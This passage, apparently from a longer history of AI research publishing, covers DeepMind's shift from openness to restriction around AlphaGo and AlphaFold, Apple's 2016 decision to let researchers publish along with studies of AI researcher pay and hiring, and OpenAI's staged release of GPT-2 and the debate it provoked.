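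Researchers also found weaknesses in the free programs. Tian and colleagues found that ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders, long diagonal chases that beginners learn to read in their first weeks. In 2022 researchers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere trained a program that won most of its games against KataGo by steering them into positions that KataGo misjudged, although amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. The researchers needed KataGo's weights to do this, and nobody outside DeepMind could have run the same test on AlphaGo.

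### What *Nature* added

Machine learning researchers could get full professional credit for a conference paper, usually sooner than for a journal article. Publishing in *Nature* gave DeepMind an audience outside the field. The journal sends forthcoming papers to journalists who agree not to publish before a set date, so the coverage appears all at once. DeepMind kept AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui secret for three months until the paper was ready. The news agency AFP's *Game over?* (2016) then covered it, mentioning possible uses in medicine and climate models and announcing the match against Lee. RealKM's *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* lists the paper among the 100 most discussed journal articles of 2016.

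The match probably mattered more to the public. Millions of people watched it, and within days South Korea's government announced an AI fund of about $860 million. Tanksley and Wunsch also link the victory to a rise of more than $350 billion in Google's market value over the next three years, but they admit that other things contributed, and Google's advertising revenue explains the rise much better. Publication in *Nature* made the result respectable to people who distrust publicity. A biologist or a government adviser might never have heard of NIPS but would know that *Nature* rejects most submissions.

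Readers in other disciplines could also use the ideas. Kumaran and Hassabis, who had both studied neuroscience, compared experience replay with the way the brain's hippocampus replays recent experiences during rest. Economists now study reinforcement learning too, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains AlphaGo Zero in some detail. Some economists would have found the method without *Nature*, but publication in a general journal made it easier to find.

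Machine learning researchers were much less welcoming when *Nature*'s publisher, Springer Nature, announced a journal for their own field in late 2017. *Nature Machine Intelligence* would charge for access. The following spring, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, a former editor of *Machine Learning*, published a statement whose signatories promised not to write, review or edit for it. More than 3,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Google's Jeff Dean. They argued that the field already had free journals and conferences and saw no need for a journal that charged readers or authors. They cited JMLR, which had replaced a commercial journal in 2001.

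Google had by then published three famous papers in *Nature*, which also charged for access, so its researchers were somewhat inconsistent in signing. But *Nature* reached people whom the field's own conferences did not, whereas a specialised journal would mainly have sold the field's papers back to its own researchers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* began publishing in January 2019 anyway and found enough authors, many of them from neighbouring sciences. Conferences and free preprints remained the main places to publish machine learning research.

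### Atari experiments and unreliable scores

DeepMind's success changed what reviewers expected of other researchers. One academic told Work in 2016 that reviewers now wrote things like "you didn't run experiments on Atari, we should reject this paper". The academic disagreed with them, and pointed out that they did not necessarily work at DeepMind. Work's other interviewees expected the fashion to pass, but some thought that ignoring it completely could damage a career. Only one person reported these reviews, but COCO had a similar effect on object detection.

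Meeting the expectation took a lot of computing. Suppose learning one game takes a week on one graphics processor. A full set of 49 games, repeated five times to average out luck, would take 245 weeks, or nearly five years of processor time. DeepMind could spread this over hundreds of processors and finish in about a week. A doctoral student with two processors would have to choose a few games or run each only once.

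Running each game once is risky because chance strongly affects results in reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) measured this effect on another popular benchmark, in which simulated robots learn to walk or run. They trained the same program ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's chance decisions. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average results differed significantly on a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016), as if the groups had used different methods. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will look lopsided by chance, so the exact p-value means little. But many published papers relied on fewer than five runs, and some reported only the best ones.

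Results also depended on the choice of code. Henderson and colleagues tested three public versions of one well-known method, TRPO, with the same settings on the same simulated running robot, and the versions scored 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher who compared a new method with the third version could report a large improvement that would disappear against the first. This can happen without cheating, because papers rarely mention the small programming decisions that cause these differences.

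Reinforcement learning is especially prone to such problems because the program produces its own training data. A small early difference leads it to different situations, where it learns different things. Mnih and colleagues had already noticed in 2013 that small changes in the weights could alter which screens the program visited, making its average score fluctuate during training.

Henderson and colleagues recommended that researchers use more runs, report the uncertainty and publish all their settings and code. One of them, Joelle Pineau, later led NeurIPS's code-sharing programme. Academics did much of the work of finding out how far to trust results from the large Atari experiments that companies had made standard, but companies helped too. In 2018 Google released Dopamine, a tested set of Atari-playing programs including DQN, so that academics could compare their work with a reliable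 version.

### AlphaFold: released, withheld, released

DeepMind's next success was in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won an international contest in predicting these shapes from the sequence of amino acids, and its predictions were often about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind had trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a free collection of about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined over half a century, mostly with public money.

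For several months DeepMind published only an outline of the method. David Baker's group at the University of Washington used it to build a similar program, RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as good. Both groups published full papers and code on the same day in July 2021, AlphaFold 2 in *Nature* and RoseTTAFold in *Science*. DeepMind also released the trained weights, at first only for non-commercial use. A week later DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database, which by 2022 contained predicted shapes for over 200 million proteins. More than two million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold 2, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker.

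AlphaFold 3 followed in May 2024, again in *Nature* but without code. It could also predict how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules, which include most drugs. Outsiders could use it only through a website that allowed a few predictions a day and excluded most possible drug molecules. By then Google's parent company owned Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery firm that Hassabis also ran. Giving away AlphaFold 3 would have cost the parent company much more than giving away AlphaFold 2, which had been valuable mainly to academics, because the new model could directly help competing drug companies.

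*Nature* normally requires authors to make their code available, but its editors had made an exception. More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter arguing that neither reviewers nor readers could properly check the claims without the code. The editors replied that much private research would go unpublished if they never made exceptions, and they also mentioned possible misuse in biology. *Nature* was lending its reputation for careful checking to a result that its reviewers could not fully check, though academics might well prefer a paper without code to no paper.

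Within days of the first complaints, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. When it did so that November, anyone could download the code for non-commercial purposes, but academics had to apply for the weights. The timing suggests that the protest worked, although DeepMind may have already planned some kind of release. Baidu and the American start-up Chai Discovery had by then released similar programs, and a few days after DeepMind's release, researchers at MIT released one that companies could use freely. As with AlphaGo Zero, withholding the code gave DeepMind an advantage that lasted months.

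### Limits on publication

ChatGPT made Google more cautious about publishing any of its AI research. In February 2023 Dean reportedly told the company's researchers that they would share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. Two months later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group to form Google DeepMind.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists. According to Investing.com's account, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers needed several approvals before publishing, and certain papers had to wait six months. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests, which does not contradict the report.

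LeCun said Facebook was at most a few months ahead of Google, so a rival may well have found a similar method before a paper under a six-month embargo appears. The embargo therefore removes much of the paper's commercial value to competitors, though students and historians can still learn from it.

Former staff said that DeepMind had held back findings that made its Gemini models look weak, and Sherwood News adds that it also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This would be more troubling than keeping a new method secret, because outsiders who see only the comparisons that suit a company may believe something false, rather than just knowing that they lack the method. The papers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how often this has happened.

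Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, called DeepMind's new rules "the end of an era of openness", according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). She found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing another project like AlphaFold so readily. Her company has an interest in free research, but AlphaFold 3 had already given her some reason to worry. "End" is too strong, since DeepMind still publishes many papers and the restrictions seem to fall mainly on work close to Gemini.

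DeepMind has also moved away from the kind of project that made it famous. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Within a year, most of the original authors had moved to other work, including Gemini and nuclear fusion, and almost a quarter of the full-time authors had left the company, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Jumper left for Anthropic in June. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, said the company had spent nine years on individual major problems and was now also building general systems to help scientists.

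A week after that report, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the researchers behind the 2013 Atari paper, took over daily operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that, according to DeepMind engineers, the lab was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research freedom. The reorganisation was mainly about management and delayed products, but it is unlikely to make publication easier. DeepMind is under pressure to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has more reason to protect its best ideas than it did as a start-up presenting its Atari program at a workshop.

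## Apple's change of policy in 2016 and the competition for researchers

Apple became more open about its research, whereas DeepMind published freely when it was small and became more guarded as its research grew more valuable. Until late 2016, Apple published almost no machine learning research, and many people in the field thought this was why it had trouble hiring. It then allowed its researchers to publish. Economists have since used data on tens of thousands of careers to study the competition for researchers, and their work gives a better idea of how much hiring explains what companies published.

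### Apple before 2016

Apple had long kept its products secret until launch, and its AI teams worked under the same rules. In October 2015 Bloomberg published a report critical of the consequences. According to AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says*, Apple had produced no AI papers, told members of its AI teams to lock their offices whenever they left, and did not tell them what similar teams in the company were doing. At NIPS in 2014, its representatives did not say who they worked for unless somebody asked.

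Richard Zemel, a computer scientist in Toronto, told Bloomberg that Apple's people were "completely out of the loop" (9to5Mac, *Apple’s artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy*, 2015). In another part of the report, Trevor Darrell, who ran a machine learning centre at Berkeley, said of hiring that the best students cared most about whether they could keep publishing and remain part of the scientific community (reposted in pbokelly, *Apple’s Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development*, 2015). Yann LeCun, whose lab at Facebook let researchers do both, said that forbidding scientists to discuss their work would "basically ruin their career", according to Business Insider.

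Darrell knew what his students wanted, but these critics all worked outside Apple, and LeCun was recruiting for a competitor. Apple was also hiring dozens of people for AI work at the time and buying start-ups such as Perceptio and VocalIQ. If Apple had trouble recruiting, it was with the few researchers whom every company wanted. Rejected job offers are private, so outsiders could not count how many of these researchers had turned Apple down.

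Vanian (2017) reported that some experts and analysts had another explanation for Apple's weakness in AI. They blamed its strict privacy rules, which limited the customer data it could use for training. Both explanations may be right, but if Apple mainly lacked data, letting its researchers publish would not have helped much.

### The announcement and the first paper

In October 2016 Apple hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon and a former student of Geoffrey Hinton's, as its director of AI research. He kept his university post, as many professors hired by Facebook did. At NIPS in Barcelona that December, he showed a slide stating that Apple's researchers could publish and that they engaged with academia, according to domain-b's *Apple to start publishing its AI research* (2016). Apple was still cautious about its audience. TOP500's *Apple’s Covert Machine Learning Strategy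 Takes a Step Out of the Shadows* describes an invitation-only meeting at the conference, and the news site Quartz later obtained the slides from that meeting.

Apple's first AI paper appeared online before the end of the month. The Christian Science Monitor's *Apple’s AI team publishes its first research paper* pointed out that Google and Microsoft had already given away whole frameworks, but Apple's paper was good. Its six authors wanted to train a network to tell where a person is looking from a picture of an eye. A graphics program can produce any number of such pictures, each labeled with the correct direction, but they look artificial, and a network trained on them does worse on real eyes.

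Apple's researchers therefore trained one network to retouch the artificial pictures and another to tell the retouched pictures from real photographs. Training the two against each other improved both. The researchers also penalised the first network for changing a picture too much, so that the eye still looked in the direction given by the label. People asked to pick out the real photographs were right 517 times out of 1,000, about as often as if they had guessed. With the original artificial pictures, people were right 162 times out of 200.

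The paper won one of the two best-paper awards at CVPR in 2017. Its method also suited a company with strict privacy rules, because it did not require anyone to label customers' photographs.

In July 2017 Apple started its *Machine Learning Journal*, a website where its engineers explained the methods behind products such as the Siri voice assistant. The journal was useful to readers, but much less useful to researchers who needed a publication record, because Apple signed the early articles with names like "Siri Team". To build a record, Apple's staff had to write conference papers, which carried their own names.

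Apple's researchers, who once hid their employer's name at conferences, now publish regularly, and the company lists their papers on its research website. In December 2023 Apple released MLX, a free framework for the processors in its own computers. MLX complements those computers, because the more useful it becomes, the more reason researchers have to buy a Mac. In April 2024 Apple released OpenELM, a family of small language models, with the trained weights and the training code. Its best-known recent paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reported that models designed to reason step by step failed completely on puzzles above a certain difficulty. Other researchers disputed how much of this was due to the way Apple had set up the test.

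### Did Apple do it to hire?

SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) attributes to Salakhutdinov the explanation that Apple wanted to attract and keep the best people. In Engadget's *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016), the reporter infers that recruitment was the most likely reason. Apple did not immediately reply to Business Insider's request for comment. Commentators cited by domain-b thought that contact with academics might also speed up Apple's research.

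Apple probably changed its policy mainly to hire researchers. It had few of the other reasons to publish, since it did not rent out computers as Google did and had no framework that it wanted outsiders to adopt. The timing also supports this explanation, because Apple announced the policy about two months after it hired a well-known professor, who would probably not have come without it. However, AppleInsider had reported rumours of a forthcoming Apple paper a year earlier, so the company may already have been considering a change.

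It is harder to say whether the policy worked, because nobody outside Apple can compare the people who applied before and after 2016. In 2019 Apple hired Ian Goodfellow, one of the best-known researchers in the field, from Google, but he left three years later, reportedly because Apple wanted its staff back in the office. Apple did not catch up in AI, and in January 2026 it announced that it would base its next language models on Google's Gemini. Permission to publish may have removed one obstacle to hiring good people, but it could not make up for a shortage of data or whatever else was holding Apple back.

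### The price of a researcher

By the time Apple changed its policy, a few researchers had become extremely expensive to hire. After AlexNet's success in 2012, Baidu offered Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever 12 million dollars to join. "We did not know how much we were worth," Hinton told Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) for *Ego, fear and money*. So the three formed a company and auctioned it, and Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid.

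DeepMind soon dropped out. Microsoft gave up when the price passed 30 million dollars, returned at 37 million and gave up again. Hinton and his students stopped the auction at 44 million, although Baidu and Google were still bidding, because they wanted to work for Google. Their company had no products, so Google in effect paid nearly 15 million dollars for each of the three researchers.

They had attracted such bids because they had published the AlexNet paper, where anyone could see what they could do. Google could offer the chance to run larger models as well as the freedom to publish. Peter Norvig, one of its research directors, told MIT Technology Review that Google had attracted Hinton by asking whether he would like to run models a hundred times larger than anyone else's.

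Pay for the best-known researchers kept rising. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to confidential US employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. In 2015 dollars, the income needed to be in the top 1 percent of those in industry rose from about $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while in universities it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew fivefold. These figures exclude unexercised stock options.

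As the gap widened, the share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 percent over the 2010s and early 2020s. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of new AI PhDs in North America who took jobs in industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to almost 70 percent in 2020.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) reports a smaller rise. Among people who finished a PhD in 2005, 39 percent worked in industry three years later, compared with 53 percent of those who finished in 2020. This study covers computer scientists of all kinds, in many countries, who had published at least one conference paper and had an online career profile. The *Science* figures cover only AI specialists and their first jobs, so the 70 percent does not apply to computer science as a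 whole. Both sources show a large shift toward industry.

Companies did much of their recruiting at the conferences where researchers presented their papers. ICLR charged sponsors between $5,000 and $100,000 for a stand and the chance to hold recruiting events. Google, Amazon and Facebook paid every year from 2017 to 2025. One researcher whom Work interviewed said the big academic conferences now looked "almost like industry fairs".

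### What researchers said in 2016

Work interviewed her twelve researchers between June and August 2016, a few months before Apple's announcement. They worked in the United States, Canada and Britain, all had PhDs, and some had moved between universities and companies more than once. The interviews lasted about half an hour each, and Work let them range over why people had chosen a university or a company and how the two influenced each other.

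Publishing still mattered to everyone who worked in industry, though those at start-ups accepted that they might have little time for it. One person's employer paid researchers extra for papers. Others said that a company could delay publication but did not prevent it, and one saw being able to publish as the reward if their start-up succeeded. They understood that companies allowed publication because papers attracted other researchers and made the company look advanced. Researchers criticised Apple for its silence, and many took it as a sign that its research had not got very far.

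The status of corporate researchers had also changed. One interviewee recalled that only a few years earlier, researchers at Microsoft or Google had seemed somewhat second-tier compared with academics. Now they gave talks on abstract subjects at the main conferences, and moving to a company no longer meant leaving the research community. This was part of the reason one person chose their employer. Another industry researcher still felt vaguely guilty about working for a large corporation and thought academia was a nobler pursuit.

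The same person felt less pressure to publish when working in industry than at a university, where researchers need papers to get their next grant. Researchers may strongly want permission to publish without wanting to publish as often as a professor has to.

Almost none of the twelve worried that companies were draining universities of talent. Half said there were too few academic jobs anyway, and one compared academia to a Ponzi scheme because each professor trains many more students than universities can employ. Most expected companies to lose interest eventually and researchers to return, but so far they have been wrong. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70 percent of AI researchers who left a university had not left industry within five years, and that 68 percent of all AI researchers worked in industry by 2019.

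Work's interviewees had recommended one another, so they may have shared opinions. Those who agreed to talk may also have had stronger views than those who did not. Most insisted that she withhold their employer's name, so a reader cannot tell whether the people who praised industry all came from one unusually generous lab. The interviews are most useful for the reasons people gave, which larger studies rarely record.

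### What freedom to publish is worth

If researchers value publishing, they should accept less money from a company that allows it. This is difficult to test because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by asking biologists who were looking for jobs about all their offers and comparing the offers made to the same person.

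An invented example shows why this matters.

| | Offer without publishing | Offer with publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Good biologist | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Outstanding biologist | $150,000 | $120,000 |

Suppose the good biologist takes the first offer and the outstanding one takes the second. Someone who sees only the jobs they accepted will find that the job that allows publishing pays $20,000 more. But each biologist would earn 20 percent less in a job that allows publishing than in one that doesn't.

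In Stern's data, employers that let scientists publish offered the same scientist roughly 20 to 25 percent less pay than employers that didn't. If a 20 percent discount applied to a lab of 100 researchers who would otherwise cost $300,000 each per year, letting them publish would save the company $6 million a year. Companies can compare this rough estimate of the hiring benefit with what they lose when rivals read their papers.

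Stern's sample was small and consisted of biologists, and machine learning researchers may feel differently. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach later surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering and found that some would have wanted a lot of extra money to give up publishing, and others very little. A company like Apple could therefore find competent people willing to work in secret, but it would lose those who cared most about publishing, including many of the most famous machine learning researchers.

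The higher salaries in industry can be consistent with Stern's findings, because he compared companies with one another, whereas Akcigit and colleagues compared companies with universities. A researcher can take a large pay rise to leave a university and still turn down an even larger one from a company that forbids publication.

In *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ahmed used 200 million American job advertisements and 1.1 million publications to test whether firms that tried to hire more AI staff later published more AI papers. They did, mainly in the fields in which they were hiring, and the link was stronger when the advertisements asked for a PhD. One would expect firms to publish in the fields in which they are hiring if papers partly serve as advertising, since papers on robots would do little to attract language researchers.

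A correlation between hiring and publishing would not prove much, because a company with a large research budget will do more of both. Ahmed therefore used differences in firms' initial exposure to AI. Exposure increases a firm's need for AI staff, and he assumes that it affects publications only through that need. The assumption is reasonable but not certain, because a company whose business suits AI may also have more interesting data and better problems to write about.

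Ahmed also used a machine learning method to estimate the commercial value of the research, and found that firms published the less valuable part of it. The firms seem to have satisfied their researchers' wish to publish while withholding what competitors would most like to know. But a company has to judge a paper's value before publishing it and can be badly wrong, as Google was with the Transformer, which it saw mainly as an improvement to a free translation service.

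### How a paper leads to a job

Stern and Ahmed looked at what companies offer, while Miserocchi and colleagues examined whether publishing a paper makes a company more likely to hire its author. People who publish are probably better researchers in other ways too, so comparing people with and without papers would not isolate the effect of publishing. The study made a fairer comparison by using ICLR's public reviews, which also cover rejected papers.

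Reviewers rated papers from 1 to 10, and 6 meant just good enough to accept. The organisers accepted most papers with an average above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. For papers in between, the outcome depended heavily on who made the decision. When NIPS had a second committee review some submissions in 2014, it rejected about 60 percent of the papers that the first had accepted. Some of the papers ICLR rejected were therefore about as good as those it accepted.

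The study followed about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. For the main results, it left out those who already worked at one of six large companies: Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. It then estimated each author's chance of acceptance, p, from the reviewers' scores and the author's age, education and earlier career, and gave each rejected author the weight

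p / (1 − p)

A rejected author who had an 80 percent chance of acceptance counts as 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 people, while one who had a 20 percent chance counts as 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. After this weighting, the rejected group consists mostly of people who closely resemble the accepted authors. The exact procedure also adjusts the weights until the two groups have the same averages for all these characteristics.

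Acceptance raised the chance of working for one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. For students and recent PhDs, the gain reached 9.4 points after three years. Men accounted for most of that gain. Women in this group became about 7 points more likely to get a tenure-track job, the kind that can lead to a permanent professorship, but had no lasting gain in employment at the large companies.

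Even after weighting, the accepted papers scored 0.38 points higher on average, so part of the effect may come from slightly better work. That difference matters less than it seems, because the study matched papers on their most common and lowest scores, and several other methods gave similar results.

Meeting recruiters at their conference stands seems to have had a small effect of its own. Having a paper accepted made students and recent PhDs about 1 percentage point more likely to join one of the conference's smaller sponsors within a year. It had no such effect for companies that had sponsored the conference only the year before or the year after. The large companies came nearly every year, so the study could not measure the effect of their stands.

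A company that lets its staff publish also helps its rivals find them. People at smaller companies who published an AI paper were about twice as likely as usual to move to one of the six giants the following year. This part of the study reports only a correlation, but it suggests that publishing is a better hiring tool for Google, which can match most offers, than for a start-up, which may be advertising its best people to Google. The risk was smaller for Apple, which could also match most offers.

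### Why the recruits publish less

Companies recruit people who publish by promising that they can continue, but people who move to companies publish much less than before. Miserocchi and colleagues report a fall of 57 percent, and Akcigit and colleagues report a fall of 65 percent. (The second study also gives 64 and 63 percent elsewhere, but its underlying estimate is just under 65.) The two results support each other, but they measure different things.

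| | Miserocchi and colleagues | Akcigit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who moved | Computer scientists in many countries who joined one of six large companies | AI researchers in the United States who left a university for any other kind of employer |
| Compared with | People who moved to tenure-track jobs | People who moved from one university to another |
| Papers counted | Those at 89 computer science conferences | Those in a general index of academic papers |
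| Time after the move | Five years | Three years |
| Difference in papers per year | −57% | −65% |

Both figures compare the researchers' output with another group's, so they reflect changes in both groups. Suppose two people each publish four papers a year. One becomes a professor and goes up to five, while the other joins a company and goes down to three. The second person's output has fallen by 25 percent, but it is now 40 percent lower than the professor's. People in new tenure-track jobs have a particularly strong reason to publish, since they will lose their jobs if they don't publish enough. Company researchers therefore look less productive compared with them than they would compared with senior professors.

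The average also covers very different jobs. Some recruits joined labs like Facebook's, where they were expected to publish. Others worked on products, and some in Akcigit and colleagues' study went to hospitals. Researchers who left universities also applied for more than six times as many patents as similar people who stayed, so at least some of their effort went into work that their employers wanted to own. Writing fewer papers may have suited some, such as Work's interviewee who had disliked the pressure to produce the next one.

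These findings are compatible with Ahmed's, because a company can publish more in order to recruit while the field as a whole publishes less. Suppose a company expands its lab from 20 researchers to 100, and each publishes one paper a year. Its output rises from 20 papers to 100. If the 80 new researchers would each have published 2.5 papers a year at a university, they now publish 80 papers a year instead of 200, and the field's total falls by 120.

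Miserocchi and colleagues made a similar calculation with real data. They estimate that about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 papers in other parts of computer science are "missing" each year because researchers chose the six companies over academic jobs. They advise caution because people who joined the companies had been publishing more and more beforehand, especially on AI. The estimate is too high if these researchers were doing so to get hired and would have slowed down anyway, and too low if they would have kept increasing their output at a university.

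The estimate also assumes that universities had jobs for them, but half of Work's interviewees said there were not enough. If a researcher who went to Google had taken a professorship instead, someone else would have missed out on it, and that person's papers might not have been written.

Papers also differ in how useful they are. After the move, researchers at the six companies became less likely to publish anything that others cited, but more likely to publish AI papers among the most-cited tenth. In other areas of computer science, their chance of writing such a paper fell. Counting papers also leaves out code and trained weights. These studies would count BERT as a single paper, although thousands of academics built their own work on the model that came with it.

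## Two disputed decisions: OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Google's language-model paper in 2020

OpenAI also recruited its first researchers by promising that they could publish. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit that would strongly encourage its staff to release papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it still published most of its research, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, and planned to share more work on safety, policy and standards.

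In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying people might use it to deceive others. In November 2020 Google told several of its researchers to withdraw a paper on the risks of such models, saying it wasn't good enough. Many researchers doubted both explanations.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a Transformer, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To improve the quality of the text, OpenAI used only pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and rated well. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as GPT. It could continue almost any opening with several paragraphs of fairly coherent English. On subjects that were common on the web, such as Brexit, about half of its continuations were reasonable. It sometimes described impossible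 events, such as fires burning under water.

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), warned that people could use a model like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training text. It knew that some other groups could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong.

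In May OpenAI turned this into a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions while it watched for harm.

| Date in 2019 | Weights | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI also gave four outside research groups early access to the full model so they could study its risks. It never released the complete training text, only a sample of about 260,000 documents.

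### The copy made at Brown University

In August 2019, soon after OpenAI released the half-size version, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of the full one. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They collected their own web pages from Reddit links and used Facebook's fastText to keep only those in English. Training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided for free. The copy scored about as well as the original on most of the tests they tried.

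Gokaslan and Cohen argued that OpenAI's strategy could work only if GPT-2 was hard to reproduce, and they had shown that it wasn't. The $50,000 cost of reproducing it is a lot for a student but very little for a government that wants to spread propaganda. They had also tried several times, without success, to ask OpenAI's researchers about details missing from the paper.

The two Brown graduate students' most lasting contribution was probably the training text, which they released as OpenWebText. Nvidia soon used it to help train a model five times the size of GPT-2. People were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023). Academics usually depended on companies for datasets and models, but OpenAI's secrecy led the students to build a dataset that other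 companies then used.

OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Not all of them published their versions. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, one independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would release his in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

### What OpenAI learned about misuse

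When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People had discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no sign that they had done so. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

The outside groups' results were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news articles out of 10. The 355-million-weight version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. These scores were useful evidence for deciding whether to release the full model, because it was hardly more convincing than the 774-million version, which OpenAI had already released.

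Detecting GPT-2's writing was difficult. OpenAI built a program that recognised about 95 percent of it, but that accuracy is too low for a website where people write most of the comments themselves. Suppose that GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 comments and that the detector classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 of GPT-2's comments, but also 5 percent of the 9,900 written by people, or 495. About 84 percent of the flagged comments would then be the work of people. A detector that was right 99.9 percent of the time would wrongly flag about 10 comments and catch nearly all of GPT-2's 100. OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least that accurate.

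### Caution or publicity?

Machine learning researchers mostly disliked the decision to withhold GPT-2, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed it, according to CSET. Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the early reaction among academics who studied language was that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to get attention.

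OpenAI had given them some grounds for this suspicion. It let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement, on condition that they published on the same day. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, wrote that no researchers he knew of had seen it (The Next Web). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted that one of the resulting headlines was "Brace for the robot apocalypse". It complained that OpenAI had listed possible dangers without seriously assessing them, and that academics could not assess them without the model (EFF). This criticism was fair, because if journalists could safely try GPT-2, so could a few professors. OpenAI more or less conceded this three months later, when it decided to share the model with outside researchers.

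The concern about misuse may still have been sincere. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI said they were not confident the model would do more good than harm, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI could release the weights later but could not take them back once they were public, as Microsoft had discovered with its dataset of faces. The nine-month delay hindered other researchers only slightly, since they had the paper from the start and a fairly large version of the model by August.

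Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, made a different argument in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said that people who one day build much more powerful AI will need examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one. On this view, it was better to practise on a model that was probably harmless than to improvise with a dangerous one. But a false alarm can make people less willing to believe the next warning. Chip Huyen of Nvidia thought the staged release achieved little for GPT-2, because others could copy the model so easily, but might set a useful precedent.

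Cohen told the same magazine that withholding GPT-2 slowed down people working on countermeasures more than people trying to copy it, because large language models were the best tools for spotting text that such models had generated. OpenAI's experiments partly support this, since its detector worked better when trained on text from larger models. But in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each size of GPT-2, including the full one, so researchers could already train detectors on the full model's output.

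EFF also objected to the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. No company could fix the public's willingness to believe fake news, so OpenAI had no obvious event to wait for. The comparison was poor, though OpenAI used the delay to study how to detect generated text.

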